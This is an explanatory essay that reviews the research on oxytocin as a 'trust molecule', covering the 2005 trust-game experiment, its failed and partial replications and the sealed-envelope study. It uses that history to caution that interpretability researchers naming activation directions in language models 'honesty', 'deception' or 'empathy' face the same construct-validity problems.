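# Oxytocin as the "trust molecule", and what its history warns about honesty, deception and empathy features in AI models

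## Background: a hormone, a game and the inside of a language model

Oxytocin is a hormone that drives contractions of the womb in labour and the release of milk in breastfeeding. It also acts as a signal in the brain, where it affects how some mammals treat their young and their mates. Kosfeld, Heinrichs and colleagues (2005), in *Oxytocin increases trust in humans*, reported that a nasal spray of the hormone made people more willing to hand money to a stranger, and oxytocin became famous as the "trust molecule". Other researchers now study the insides of language models, the programs behind chatbots, and report finding internal quantities that go along with honesty, deception or empathy. Although a hormone and a computer program have little in common, both kinds of research infer a character trait from a measured number, and oxytocin researchers have had some twenty years to find out how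 that inference can go wrong.

### Oxytocin in rats and voles

Oxytocin is a chain of nine amino acids made by nerve cells in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain. Some of these cells reach down to the pituitary gland, which releases oxytocin into the blood during labour and breastfeeding. Others extend to many areas of the brain. *Oxytocin release patterns and effects*, a review, stresses that both sexes release oxytocin from infancy to old age.

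The idea that oxytocin might be a social hormone began with experiments on rats. A female rat that has never given birth normally avoids pups. In 1979 Pedersen and Prange removed the ovaries of such rats, primed them with the sex hormone oestrogen and injected oxytocin straight into their brains. Within hours the rats were mothering pups that were not their own. Later researchers got a similar result in sheep, when primed ewes that were not pregnant accepted a lamb.

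Leng, Leng and Ludwig (2022) describe several limits of these experiments in *Oxytocin—a social peptide?*. One group repeated the rat result but others could not, apparently because of small differences in procedure, such as how long a rat had spent getting used to the test cage. The dose was larger than all the oxytocin in a rat's brain, and the effect did not appear without the priming hormones. Reviewers also disagree about whether mothering requires oxytocin. Leng and colleagues cite mice bred without the hormone or its receptor that cannot feed their pups but otherwise seem to care for them normally. But *Conserved and differing functions of the endocrine system across different social systems* cites consistent deficits in animals that lack the receptor.

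The vole experiments are cleaner. Prairie voles are rodents that form lasting pairs, and mating helps the bond to form. In *Oxytocin administered centrally facilitates formation of a partner preference* (1994), the experimenters fitted females with tiny pumps that released either oxytocin or an inert fluid, housed each female with a male for six hours, and then let her choose between that male and an unfamiliar one. Females that had received enough oxytocin into the brain preferred the partner. Oxytocin under the skin had no effect, and a drug that blocks oxytocin receptors in the brain inhibited the preference. Most studies of behaviour do not test a substance in all three ways, by adding it, blocking it and varying the route. However, *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis*, a review, notes that voles without working oxytocin receptors still form pairs. Montane voles, a related species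 that forms no such preference after mating, have their oxytocin receptors in different parts of the brain.

By then researchers had begun to describe oxytocin's effects in broader terms. *Oxytocin--a neuropeptide for affiliation* (1992) reviewed the rat and vole findings and called the hormone's effects "prosocial". That word fits mothering and pairing well enough, but it fits other findings of the period badly. Leng and colleagues mention a 1991 study in which oxytocin made male squirrel monkeys more aggressive, though only the dominant ones. Nave, Camerer and McCullough (2015), in *Does Oxytocin Increase Trust in Humans?*, add that oxytocin plays a part in maternal aggression and in avoiding infected animals, neither of which has much to do with trusting strangers. Kosfeld and colleagues relied on the prosocial findings. They argued that if oxytocin helps animals overcome their natural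 avoidance of one another, it might also help people approach strangers.

### The trust game

To test that, they needed a behaviour they could measure. Economists already had one in the trust game, whose simple form dates from 1995. Two players, anonymous to each other, each start with 12 units of money. One, the investor, may send some of it to the other, the trustee, and the experimenter triples the amount. The trustee then decides how much to give back.

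Suppose the investor sends 8 units and keeps 4. The 8 become 24, and the trustee, who already had 12, now holds 36 and may return any amount from nothing to all of it. If the trustee returns 16, both players finish with 20, up from the 12 they started with. If the trustee returns nothing, the investor has 4 and the trustee has 36. The trustee faces no penalty for this, either under the rules or in a later round. A trustee who cares only about money will therefore return nothing, and an investor who expects this will send nothing. Experimenters use the amount sent to measure trust and the amount returned to measure trustworthiness. They pay the winnings in real money so that the decisions affect how much the players earn.

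An investor might also send money because they like to gamble. Many experimenters therefore add a risk game, in which the investor faces the same choice but chance decides the return. Kosfeld and colleagues matched the odds in their risk game to what real trustees had done in the trust game, so the two games differed only in whether the investor had a human partner.

### How to read an experiment

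A drug experiment compares people who took the drug with people who took a placebo, which matches the drug in everything except the active ingredient. Chance decides who gets which. The placebo spray of 2005 contained every ingredient of the real spray except the oxytocin, so that no one could tell the two apart by smell. In a double-blind experiment, neither the participants nor the staff who deal with them know who got the drug until the end, so their expectations don't affect the result.

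Two groups will differ a little even if the drug does nothing. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the drug has no effect. People very often misread it as the probability that the finding is wrong. By convention, researchers call a result "significant" when p falls below 0.05. A one-sided test counts only differences in the predicted direction, which roughly halves the p-value when the result goes that way.

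A p-value also doesn't measure how big an effect is. Researchers use an effect size for that, most often d, which is the difference between the two group averages divided by the spread within the groups. If investors on placebo send 6 units on average, investors on the drug send 7.5, and the typical spread around each average is 3, then d is 0.5. Psychologists usually call that a medium effect.

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. It depends heavily on the number of participants. With 30 people in each group and a true d of 0.5, a standard two-sided test gives a significant result a little less than half the time. Reaching 80 per cent power takes about 64 people per group, or nearly 400 if the true d is 0.2. Low power also inflates the effects that studies report. With 30 people per group, only an observed d above roughly 0.5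 counts as significant, so if the true effect is 0.2, any study of that size that detects it will report an effect more than twice as large as the real one. If journals prefer significant results, readers will see these inflated estimates.

Registered reports are one remedy. A journal or review body examines the methods and planned analysis, and accepts the study before anyone collects data. This prevents researchers from picking whichever analysis gives the result they want, and journals from rejecting a paper because its results are uninteresting.

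A non-significant result does not show that an effect is absent, since the study may have been too small to detect it. An equivalence test can show that any effect is too small to matter. Researchers state the smallest effect they would care about, say a d of 0.2, and test whether the data rule out effects that large or larger. A small study will often fail both the significance test and the equivalence test, leaving it unclear whether the drug works.

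Both fields use a few more terms. A moderator is a trait or circumstance that changes the size or direction of an effect, as when a drug works only in anxious people. Moderators are often real, but a researcher who tests twenty of them at the 0.05 level should expect about one to appear by chance. A confounder is something that varies together with the property of interest and could explain the result instead. In the trust game, the obvious confounder is willingness to take risks. A manipulation check tests whether an intervention reached and changed its target, for instance whether a drug got into the brain. A positive control tests a measure on a case where researchers already know the effect exists. If the measure doesn't detect the effect there, a null result elsewhere is only weak evidence that the effect is absent.

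### The inside of a language model

A language model is a program that continues a text. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes the process for psychologists. The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through several dozen layers. In every layer it computes an internal state for each token, which is a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can record and overwrite every activation, run the model again and then restore the original values, a degree of access that no neuroscientist has to a human brain.

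Interpretability is the study of how those internal numbers lead to the model's output. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes the field's "mechanistic" branch as reverse engineering, which means breaking the computation into components a person can understand.

Most of the work discussed here relies on directions in the space of a model's activations. The activations for a text are several thousand numbers, which fix a point in that space just as two numbers fix a point on a map. To find a direction, researchers might record the activations for a few hundred texts by people and a few hundred by an AI, then calculate the average point of each group. The arrow from the human average to the AI average is a direction, and the position of a new text along it works as a score for how AI-like the text is. Not every property has to correspond to a direction in this way,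 but *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) refers to a large body of evidence that many do.

A probe is a simple classifier, trained on labelled examples, that uses activations to predict a property, such as whether a statement is a lie. Researchers often grade probes by AUROC, which is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest statement. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than chance, and below 0.5 means the probe tends to score honest statements higher than lies. Because AUROC measures only ranking, anyone using the probe as an alarm still has to choose the score that triggers it. A probe with a high AUROC can raise many false alarms if that threshold is badly chosen or if lies are rare.

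Probing doesn't change the model, but steering and ablation do. In steering, researchers add a direction to the activations while the model writes and see whether the text shifts, for example towards a more cheerful tone. In ablation, they set a component to zero or to its average value, or take a direction out of the activations, and see what the model can no longer do. The vole experimenters used the same two methods when they infused oxytocin and when they blocked its receptor. Researchers need both because they test different things. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Same Outcome, Different Readout* that steering tests whether pushing along a direction can change behaviour, while removal tests whether behaviour depends on that direction when nobody is pushing.

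Researchers choose the property in advance when they build a probe or a steering direction, but a sparse autoencoder learns its directions without labels. Single units inside a model often respond to several unrelated things, because the network packs more concepts into its activations than it has units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild those activations from a few active parts, called features, each with its own direction. The full set of features is much larger, and Zhang and colleagues give a typical size of 16 to 128 times the length of the original list of activations. After training, a person or another model looks at what makes a feature active and names it, so a name like "deception" is an interpretation of examples.

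### From a number to a name

In both fields, researchers find a measurable quantity that goes along with a behaviour. They, or people who write about their work, then name the quantity after a virtue or a vice. In the oxytocin studies, the quantity is a dose of hormone and the behaviour is how much money an investor sends. In language models, the quantity is a position along a direction and the behaviour is giving false answers. Nave and colleagues list "love hormone", "liquid trust" and "moral molecule" among the popular names for oxytocin. Li and colleagues note that interpretability papers now describe directions in terms of emotion, pain and dopamine-like reward.

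Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is named after. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers can't observe intelligence or anxiety directly and have to infer them from scores. Testing it means comparing the proposed interpretation of a score with other possible explanations. A good measure of trust should agree with other measures of trust and should not react to things unrelated to trust. The risk game is a check of the second kind. If a drug raises the sums people send in both the trust game and the risk game, "trust" is probably the wrong word for what it changes. A probe for lying needs similar checks. For example, it should give a low score to an honest account of somebody else's fraud.

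With models, the difficulty starts earlier, in the definition. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that words such as "deception" depend on intention, which is hard to define formally even for people. Researchers therefore measure a proxy, often a different one in each paper, but use the same human word for all of them. Psychologists call the resulting error the jingle fallacy, which *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) explains as treating different constructs as equivalent because they share a name.

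*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) proposes redefining each human term for machines, so that it keeps its role in the theory without implying that the mechanism is the human one. This is less drastic than dropping the terms altogether, which would be awkward for research that aims to find out whether models deceive people. Once redefined, "deception" in a model might mean producing a statement that the model internally represents as false, with no claim about motives. Researchers would still have to show that their measure detects deception in this sense and not, say, fiction or role-play. Larger samples will not settle this, because a confounder that is present in every sample will replicate as reliably as a real effect.

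## The 2005 trust experiment and its replications

Kosfeld and colleagues tested 194 male students in Zurich, 128 in the trust game and 66 in the risk game. Each man took three puffs of spray in each nostril, and for about half of them the spray contained a total of 24 international units of oxytocin. The men started to play 50 minutes later. In the meantime they filled in questionnaires and spent five minutes in a waiting area, where those at the same table could talk. The experimenters told them that nobody would play with anyone from his own table. They included this social contact because animal research had suggested that oxytocin's effects depend on the social surroundings, and it later mattered for the replications.

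Investors could send 0, 4, 8 or 12 units. Each made the decision four times, with a new partner each time and without learning what earlier partners had returned. The analysis used the average of the four decisions. Kosfeld and colleagues excluded 16 of the 194 men, most for using the spray incorrectly. That left 29 investors on oxytocin and 29 on placebo.

### What the 2005 experiment found

Investors on oxytocin sent 9.6 units on average, and those on placebo sent 8.1. Thirteen of the 29 men on oxytocin sent the maximum, compared with six of the 29 on placebo. Nave and colleagues later calculated a medium effect size (d = 0.51).

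The main result had a p-value of 0.029 on a one-sided test. Kosfeld and colleagues had predicted the direction of the effect, so a one-sided test is defensible, but they used two-sided tests for the risk game, the trustees and the investors' expectations. In Nave and colleagues' reanalysis, the two-sided p-value for the main result is 0.057. The 0.05 threshold is arbitrary, but this was a borderline result from 58 investors, and a large literature grew up around it. Leng and colleagues mapped the citations between oxytocin papers and found a cluster of 453 papers, mostly about the spray in humans, in which this one was the most cited.

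Kosfeld and colleagues also tried to identify what kind of change they had observed. Trustees on oxytocin returned no more money than trustees on placebo, whatever sum they had received, so the hormone didn't seem to make people more generous in general. Questionnaires on mood and calmness showed no effect either.

After each decision, the investors also stated how much they expected to get back. The men on oxytocin sent more money, but the two groups' expectations did not differ significantly. People usually trust someone because they expect that person to treat them well, so "trust" is an awkward word for this effect.

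Kosfeld and colleagues suggested that oxytocin weakens betrayal aversion, the dislike of being let down by a person over and above the dislike of losing money. They conceded that this cannot be the whole explanation. Nobody can betray an investor in the risk game, so if oxytocin only removed betrayal aversion, investors given it in the trust game should have sent about as much as people do in the risk game, but they sent more. Kosfeld and colleagues therefore added a second motive, a wish to increase the total sum that the two players share. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

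### Was it trust or risk-taking?

The risk game was the best part of the design. The men who played it sent 7.5 units on average whether they had taken oxytocin or a placebo. Kosfeld and colleagues concluded that oxytocin affects trust rather than the willingness to take risks.

This claim is about a difference between two effects, so it needs a test of that difference. A significant effect in one game and a non-significant effect in the other are not enough. With groups of about 30, the estimates are so uncertain that one could easily be significant and the other not, even if oxytocin had the same effect in both games.

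Kosfeld and colleagues reported two related tests, but neither measures whether oxytocin had a larger effect in the trust game than in the risk game. The first compared the men on oxytocin in the two games and found a clear difference (p = 0.010). It left out the placebo groups, and people might send more to a human partner than to a random device even without the hormone. The men on placebo did send slightly more in the trust game, 8.1 units against 7.5. The second test found that the four groups differed significantly when taken together (p = 0.035), but that the three groups other than the oxytocin investors in the trust game did not.

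The paper's published averages and standard deviations allow a rough version of the missing test. The calculation below is an independent approximation and does not come from Kosfeld and colleagues. The difference between the two effects is

(9.6 − 8.1) − (7.5 − 7.5) = 1.5 units.

Each of the four averages has its own uncertainty, which depends on the spread within the group and on the number of men in it. The standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, combines all four:

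√(2.8²/29 + 3.1²/29 + 3.3²/31 + 3.4²/30) ≈ 1.16 units.

Dividing 1.5 by 1.16 gives about 1.3, which corresponds to a two-sided p of about 0.2. The 95 per cent interval runs from roughly −0.8 to 3.8 units. The data are therefore compatible with either a large effect on trust alone or an equal effect on trust and risk-taking.

The experiment was too small for the question, and none of this shows that oxytocin makes people gamble. If the true difference were 1.5 units, a study this size would detect it only about one time in four. Reaching 80 per cent power would require about 550 investors, instead of the 119 who played the two games. The calculation also assumes that the averages follow a bell curve, which is only approximately right when players have four options and many choose the highest. A better method might change the p-value somewhat, but probably wouldn't bring it close to 0.05.

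### Six follow-ups

By 2015 Nave and colleagues knew of six further experiments that combined the spray with a trust game, though none exactly copied the 2005 experiment. In the first, run in 2008 by Baumgartner, Heinrichs and colleagues, including three of the original researchers, 49 men played inside a brain scanner. The investors played the first six rounds without feedback. These rounds most resembled the 2005 experiment, and the two groups' average transfers differed by only about 0.1 of a unit out of 12. The experimenters then told the investors, falsely, that half of their partners had returned nothing. In the next rounds the men on placebo cut their transfers, while the men on oxytocin did not (p = 0.05).

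This suggested a new hypothesis, that oxytocin protects trust after a betrayal. Klackl and colleagues repeated the procedure in 2013 with 40 men and no scanner, and found no general effect of oxytocin and no influence of the feedback. A year later, Yao and colleagues had men and women play with one fair partner and three who kept everything, then gave the players the spray. Some of the unfair partners then sent an apology or offered compensation. When the players met the same partners in a surprise extra round, oxytocin did not increase trust in any of them, and the women on oxytocin trusted less than the women on placebo.

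Mikolajczak and colleagues reported the most favourable of the follow-ups in 2010. Their 60 players read short descriptions of invented partners, some of whom sounded reliable (they practised first aid, for example) and some unreliable (they played violent sports). Oxytocin raised transfers only to the reliable partners, which looks like a sensible kind of trust. But the players also invested with a computer that responded at random, and oxytocin had its largest effect there. When Nave and colleagues reanalysed the data and used the computer game to adjust for each player's attitude to risk, the effect on trust was far from significant. The computer game was not identical to the 2005 risk game, but the result weakens the claim that oxytocin does not affect risk-taking.

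In the remaining two experiments, Barraza had investors play four rounds with the same partner, and Ebert and colleagues tested 13 healthy people under both oxytocin and placebo. Neither found a reliable effect of oxytocin on trust. Ebert and colleagues also tested people with borderline personality disorder, who became less trusting on oxytocin.

| Experiment | Investors | Main departure from the 2005 design | d (95% interval) |
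|---|---|---|---|
| Kosfeld and colleagues, 2005 | 58 | None | 0.51 (−0.02 to 1.03) |
| Klackl and colleagues, 2013 | 40 | Invented partners, half of whom return nothing | 0.42 (−0.21 to 1.05) |
| Mikolajczak and colleagues, 2010 | 59 | Invented partners with descriptions | 0.25 (−0.27 to 0.76) |
| Baumgartner and colleagues, 2008 | 49 | Brain scanner, false news of betrayal | 0.23 (−0.33 to 0.80) |
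| Ebert and colleagues, 2013 | 13 | Mostly women, each tested on drug and placebo | 0.08 (−0.69 to 0.85) |
| Barraza, 2010 | 66 | Same partner throughout, with feedback | −0.21 (−0.73 to 0.30) |
| Yao and colleagues, 2014 | 94 | Men and women, spray given after a betrayal | −0.34 (−0.74 to 0.07) |

Nave and colleagues pooled all seven experiments, which by their count covered 481 people, in a meta-analysis, a weighted average that gives more precise studies more influence. They found an effect size (d) of 0.077, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.124 to 0.278. They had deliberately favoured oxytocin by leaving out the games with unreliable partners and the patients with borderline personality disorder, and by not correcting for studies that researchers might have run and never published. An experiment would need more than 400 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect even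 as large as 0.278, the top of the interval, and none up to then had come close to that size.

The pooled figure includes the 2005 experiment. Averaging only the other six in the same way gives a d of almost exactly zero, with an interval of about −0.22 to 0.22. This is again a rough calculation that is not in the paper.

A fair objection to this average is that it gives the most weight to Yao and colleagues' experiment, which is among the least like the original. Nave and colleagues separately analyzed the games that people played before any news of betrayal. In those games, d was 0.19 (p = 0.11) with the 2005 experiment included, and it falls to about 0.11 without it. So a small effect was still possible after 2015, but there was little evidence for one.

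If oxytocin increases trust, the effect should also appear in other measures of trust, and Nave and colleagues looked at some of these. Gaffey and Wirth had given people standard questionnaires about faith in others and the benevolence of the world, and found no effect of oxytocin in any of three studies or when all 140 participants were combined. Theodoridou and colleagues reported that people on oxytocin rated strangers' faces as more trustworthy and attractive. Other researchers often cite this as evidence about trust, but the reported effect was on the two ratings combined. Judging from the error bars in the published graph, Nave and colleagues concluded that the effect on trustworthiness alone was not reliably different from zero.

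### The registered replication of 2020

The follow-ups had problems besides small samples. In *Oxytocin and Trust*, a plain-language account of their later work, Declerck, Boone and colleagues complain that many were not true replications because the researchers had changed the procedure. Economists usually keep players completely anonymous so that personal likes and dislikes don't affect the results. But if oxytocin works by strengthening people's responses to social cues, an experiment without those cues might miss its effect. The men in the 2005 experiment had at least sat and talked with other participants.

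*A registered replication study on oxytocin and trust* (Declerck, Boone and colleagues, 2020) tested this idea. Ernst Fehr, the 2005 paper's senior author, co-wrote it. The registered report's main hypothesis was that oxytocin would increase trust more after brief social contact than under anonymity.

The team ran 11 pilot sessions to find the right amount of contact between participants. If placebo investors already send nearly everything, oxytocin has little room to raise transfers. In one session, groups of men and women met, shook hands and talked about their hobbies, and the average transfer reached 10.9 units out of 12. In another, eight men sat at a table in silence for five minutes, which was so awkward that the average fell to 7.5. The final version was a compromise in which eight men sat together for eight minutes, filled in questionnaires and could talk if they wished. In the anonymous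 condition, the men sat in private cubicles and never met.

The contact differed from that of 2005 in that players in 2020 knew their partner was one of the seven men they had just met, whereas players in 2005 knew he was not from their own table. The other 2020 condition involved less contact than the original, so neither condition matched it exactly.

The experiment included 677 men in Magdeburg and Antwerp, 326 in the contact condition and 351 in the anonymous one. A sample of 166 would have been enough to detect an effect as large as the original with 95 per cent power. In the anonymous condition, oxytocin raised transfers by 0.52 units (interval −0.27 to 1.31, p = 0.20). The researchers had expected a larger effect in the contact condition, but the effect calculated from the published estimates was about −0.14 units (approximate interval −1 to 0.7). Both intervals exclude the 1.5-unit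 effect reported in 2005.

Declerck and colleagues also compared statistical models. Depending on their prior assumptions, the data were between about 11 and 21 times more probable under a model with no effects than under one in which the effect of oxytocin depended on contact. This is stronger evidence against such an effect than a nonsignificant result alone.

The researchers checked for several possible problems with the experiment. Blocked noses made no difference to the result. Men on oxytocin who found the spray uncomfortable sent less, but leaving out everyone with more than negligible discomfort hardly changed the main estimates. Participants could not tell which spray they had taken. A separate problem, which affects every experiment with the spray, is whether enough of the hormone reached the brain.

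The trust game did seem to measure something like trust. Two weeks before the experiment, the men had answered a questionnaire about their general disposition to trust. Those who scored one standard deviation higher sent about 1.2 units more, while their attitude to risk predicted almost nothing. A bad measure therefore can't easily explain why the experiment found no effect of oxytocin.

The researchers concluded that the simple and general hypothesis that oxytocin increases trust "can no longer be endorsed". Contact had not helped, and they suggested that the meeting may have produced negative social cues instead of the intended positive ones. In questionnaires after the game, the men who had met reported feeling less connected to one another than the men who had not.

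### The hint about low-trusting men

After the planned tests, Declerck and colleagues split the men at the median score on the trust questionnaire. Among the low-trusting men who played anonymously, oxytocin raised transfers by 1.31 units above a placebo average of 7.04, an increase of about 19 per cent (p = 0.039). Among the high-trusting men, it lowered transfers slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant. After social contact, the estimated effect on low-trusting men was also slightly negative.

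An effect only in this group makes some psychological sense, because high-trusting men on placebo already sent 9.7 of their 12 units and had little room to send more. But Declerck and colleagues also looked at subgroups or interactions based on attitude to risk, selfishness, autistic traits and sociability, and a p-value of 0.039 is not remarkable after that many comparisons. They wrote in *Oxytocin and Trust* that they had not anticipated the result and that readers should treat it with caution.

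As with the risk game, the claim is that oxytocin affects one group more than another. Applying the same rough test to the published estimates for anonymous play gives a difference of 1.76 units in oxytocin's effect between low-trusting and high-trusting men, with a p-value of about 0.04. That analysis leaves out 29 men who scored exactly at the median. Moving them into the high-trusting group, as the authors did in an alternative version, raises the p-value to about 0.06. Neither p-value accounts for the other subgroups. The claim was therefore little more than a reasonable hypothesis to test on new people.

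### Two results from 2026

Two groups have since reported new experiments, and at first sight they disagree.

Kroll, Schruers and colleagues (2026), none of whom had worked on the 2005 experiment, repeated it with 211 people in *Absence of a meaningful effect of intranasal oxytocin on trusting behavior*. Theirs was also a registered report, which Romain Espinosa recommended for Peer Community In Registered Reports, which reviews study plans independently of any journal. They planned to test 110 people per group with the same dose as in 2005, according to the Dutch trial register Onderzoek met mensen.

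They found no evidence that oxytocin increased trust. With only 211 people, their equivalence test was inconclusive. They had planned for this and combined their data with data from 321 men in the 2020 replication. In the pooled sample of 532, the equivalence test succeeded, placing the effect within the range they had set as negligible.

Kroll and colleagues use "negligible" in a practical sense, to mean that the effect is too small to be of interest in most laboratory studies, because few laboratories could recruit enough people to study anything smaller. Two groups of 266 people have 80 per cent power to detect a d of about 0.24. An effect below that could still matter to a theory of how oxytocin works.

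Kroll and colleagues also asked whether the effect depended on people's baseline trust, sensitivity to reward or sensitivity to punishment, and found no evidence that it did.

Vogt, Bengart and colleagues (2026), in *Oxytocin increases trust in men low in dispositional trust*, directly tested the hint from 2020. They used a questionnaire to select 359 men with a low disposition to trust, and they preregistered the hypothesis, meaning they recorded it before the experiment. The game was completely anonymous. According to AlphaGalileo's *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust*, a press release, each player started with 12 euros and investors could send 0, 4, 8 or 12. epocrates, a medical news service, reports that they played a single round. Men on oxytocin sent about 15 per cent more than men on placebo, a significant difference with and without adjustment for personality traits.

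This is the best evidence so far that oxytocin can affect behaviour in the trust game. The hypothesis was stated in advance and tested on six times as many investors as in 2005. But the claim it supports is much narrower than the old one. A working paper from October 2025 was titled *Oxytocin increases trust in humans with a low disposition to trust*. In the published title, "humans" became "men", which is what the sample justifies.

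The social setting has also changed. Kosfeld and colleagues arranged some contact before the game because they thought contact was necessary for oxytocin to work, and the 2020 team predicted a larger effect with contact than without. Vogt and colleagues, however, confirmed an effect that occurs when the players never meet. Their experiment supports a hypothesis that came out of the failed replication, but it does not replicate the 2005 finding in unselected students.

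### Do the two results conflict?

Kroll and colleagues could be right that the general effect is too small for most laboratories to detect, even if Vogt and colleagues are right about low-trusting men. Suppose that low-trusting men on placebo send about 7 units, as they did in 2020. A 15 per cent increase is then about one unit. If roughly half of an ordinary sample is low-trusting and oxytocin does nothing to the other half, the average effect is half a unit, or a d of around 0.14 given the spread of transfers in the 2020 data. Detecting that with 80 per cent power would take about 800 people per group.

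The two papers point to different conclusions about baseline trust, but Kroll and colleagues had little chance of seeing the pattern that Vogt and colleagues describe. On the same assumptions, an experiment with 211 people would detect the difference between low-trusting and high-trusting participants less than one time in five. Even one with 532 people would detect it only a little more than one time in three. Their null result on this point is therefore only weak evidence against the low-trust hypothesis.

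Vogt and colleagues conclude that oxytocin has a "selective" effect, and the University of Zurich's *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust* repeats the word. But their study included only low-trusting men, so it cannot show that oxytocin affects high-trusting men less. The evidence for that part of the claim is still the exploratory comparison from 2020, which had a p-value of 0.04 or 0.06, and the lack of a general effect in larger samples.

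Vogt and colleagues found no sign that the effect grew as trust fell in their sample. In the 2020 study, the estimated effect had grown steadily as trust scores fell and was clearest in a group of 82 men with quite low scores. The new sample covers only part of the trust scale, which makes a trend harder to detect, so the two findings don't directly contradict each other. Still, if low trust makes people respond to oxytocin, the least trusting men should respond most.

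No one knows why low-trusting men would respond to oxytocin, either. Fehr suggested in the university's release that it may strengthen the expectation that others will cooperate, or reduce the fear of being cheated. The first explanation fits badly with the 2005 data, in which investors on oxytocin sent more without expecting more back.

### The 219 earlier men

Vogt and colleagues also pooled their 359 participants with 219 low-trusting men from a previous sample. Across all 578 men, oxytocin increased transfers by 16.9 per cent. They write in their abstract that this "further strengthens" their conclusion, but whether it does depends on where the 219 men came from.

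The 2020 replication is by far the most likely source, although the published descriptions do not name the earlier study. Vogt, Declerck and Fehr, three of the four authors, worked on both. In its release, the university calls the earlier study comparable and says that the new experiment confirms a finding already apparent in an earlier investigation. The figures also fit. If the new men showed an increase of 15 per cent and the combined group 16.9 per cent, the earlier men must have shown about 20 per cent, close to the 19 per cent in the exploratory analysis.

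The number of men fits less well. The low-trusting half of the 2020 sample contained 332 men, and only about 170 of them would have played anonymously if contact and anonymity were evenly spread. To get 219, Vogt and colleagues would have had to set the cut-off for "low-trusting" somewhat higher than the 2020 median. They may well have done so to match the questionnaire scores of their new recruits, but this is a guess.

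If these are the same men, the pooled estimate does not independently test the hypothesis. Declerck and colleagues focused on low-trusting men because the effect among them looked large. Some of that was probably luck, and adding the same men to the new sample counts that luck as evidence for the hypothesis it helped suggest. The pooled estimate would tend to be too high and its p-value too low. The better figure is the 15 per cent from the 359 new men, whose results could not have influenced the choice of hypothesis.

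Kroll and colleagues also drew on the 2020 data, for 321 of their 532 participants. They were testing an existing hypothesis, so this reuse was not circular. But some of the same men may now count in one pooled analysis as evidence that oxytocin has no meaningful effect on trust, and in the other as evidence that it has an effect in a subgroup. The new evidence from 2026 consists of 211 people in one experiment and 359 in the other. No independent group has yet repeated the second experiment with men selected for low trust.

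## The sealed-envelope experiment and the unpublished results

The trust game measures trust with money, so a drug that changes how people feel about money or risk can appear to change trust. Mikolajczak, Pinon and colleagues (2010), at the Université catholique de Louvain in Belgium, tried to avoid this problem by replacing the money with secrets in *Oxytocin not only increases trust when money is at stake*. They gave 60 men either oxytocin or a placebo, then had them fill in a questionnaire about their sexual practices and fantasies and put it in an envelope. The experimenter told the men that he would not look at their answers, which a colleague would run through an optical reader, and that they could seal the envelope and even tape it shut.

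Leaving the envelope open counted as the most trusting choice, and sealing and taping it as the least. On placebo, 24 of the 30 men (80 per cent) sealed and taped the envelope, and one left it open. On oxytocin, two men (7 per cent) sealed and taped it, and 18 left it open. The effect size (d) was 2.29, more than four times that of the 2005 trust experiment.

In their abstract, Mikolajczak and colleagues described the men on oxytocin as "44 times more trusting" than the men on placebo. This figure appears to be an odds ratio. On oxytocin, 18 men left the envelope open and 12 did not, so the odds were 1.5 to 1. On placebo, one man left it open and 29 did not, so the odds were 1 to 29. Dividing the first odds by the second gives 43.5. If one more man on placebo had left his envelope open, the ratio would have been 21.

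The experiment was only single-blind. The men did not know which spray they had taken, but the experimenter did. This weakens any drug experiment, but it was worse here because the experimenter was also the person the men had to trust. If he was slightly warmer towards the men on oxytocin, or mentioned the tape a little more pointedly to the men on placebo, he could have unintentionally produced the result.

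### Two double-blind replications

At first, the researchers reused the envelope task as a manipulation check in an experiment on another subject, not to check their own finding. They chose it because it was quick and seemed to respond strongly to oxytocin. If oxytocin changed what people did with the envelope but not how they did on a new task, the drug was evidently working, and the null result would mean more.

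In *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust*, Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues (2015) reported that the envelope task did not give the expected result in their first experiment, so they repeated it in a second to clear up the discrepancy. Both experiments were double-blind and used the same dose as in 2010. The first, with 95 men, was mainly about whether people want things more when they see others looking at those things. Its envelope held an evaluation of the experimenters, with questions such as what their three greatest flaws were. The second, with 61 men, was mainly about compassion and returned to the earlier questionnaire about sex. The original experimenter ran the envelope task in the first experiment and supervised the second.

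Oxytocin had no significant effect in either study. The counts below, like those for 2010 above, are calculated from Lane and colleagues' published averages and standard deviations. For each group, only one set of whole numbers matches those figures.

| Experiment | Group | Sealed and taped | Sealed only | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, single-blind | Placebo (30 men) | 24 (80%) | 5 (17%) | 1 (3%) |
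| | Oxytocin (30) | 2 (7%) | 10 (33%) | 18 (60%) |
| First replication, double-blind | Placebo (48) | 7 (15%) | 25 (52%) | 16 (33%) |
| | Oxytocin (47) | 4 (9%) | 33 (70%) | 10 (21%) |
| Second replication, double-blind | Placebo (29) | 4 (14%) | 17 (59%) | 8 (28%) |
| | Oxytocin (32) | 2 (6%) | 26 (81%) | 4 (13%) |

The placebo results in this table are odd. In 2010 four out of five men on placebo taped their envelopes, but in the replications about one in seven did. Roughly two thirds of the lost difference between the groups comes from this change, and the rest comes from the men on oxytocin, far fewer of whom left the envelope open. Neuroskeptic pointed out in *More Doubts Over The Oxytocin And Trust Theory*, a blog post for Discover magazine, that the researchers neither explained nor discussed the change on placebo.

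About 70 per cent of the men on placebo still closed their envelopes, which left plenty of room for oxytocin to raise their trust. This supports Neuroskeptic's view that the original result can't be defended by saying these men were now too trusting for oxytocin to raise their trust further.

The setting had also changed, from a psychology laboratory to a university hospital, where people may expect more privacy. But that should have made both groups more open, and the men on oxytocin became less open. An experimenter who knew in 2010 which men had taken oxytocin could have made them more trusting and the others more wary, which would explain both changes. This is the best available explanation, though nobody has tested it. The replications differed from the original in several ways at once, so they cannot show that blinding made the difference.

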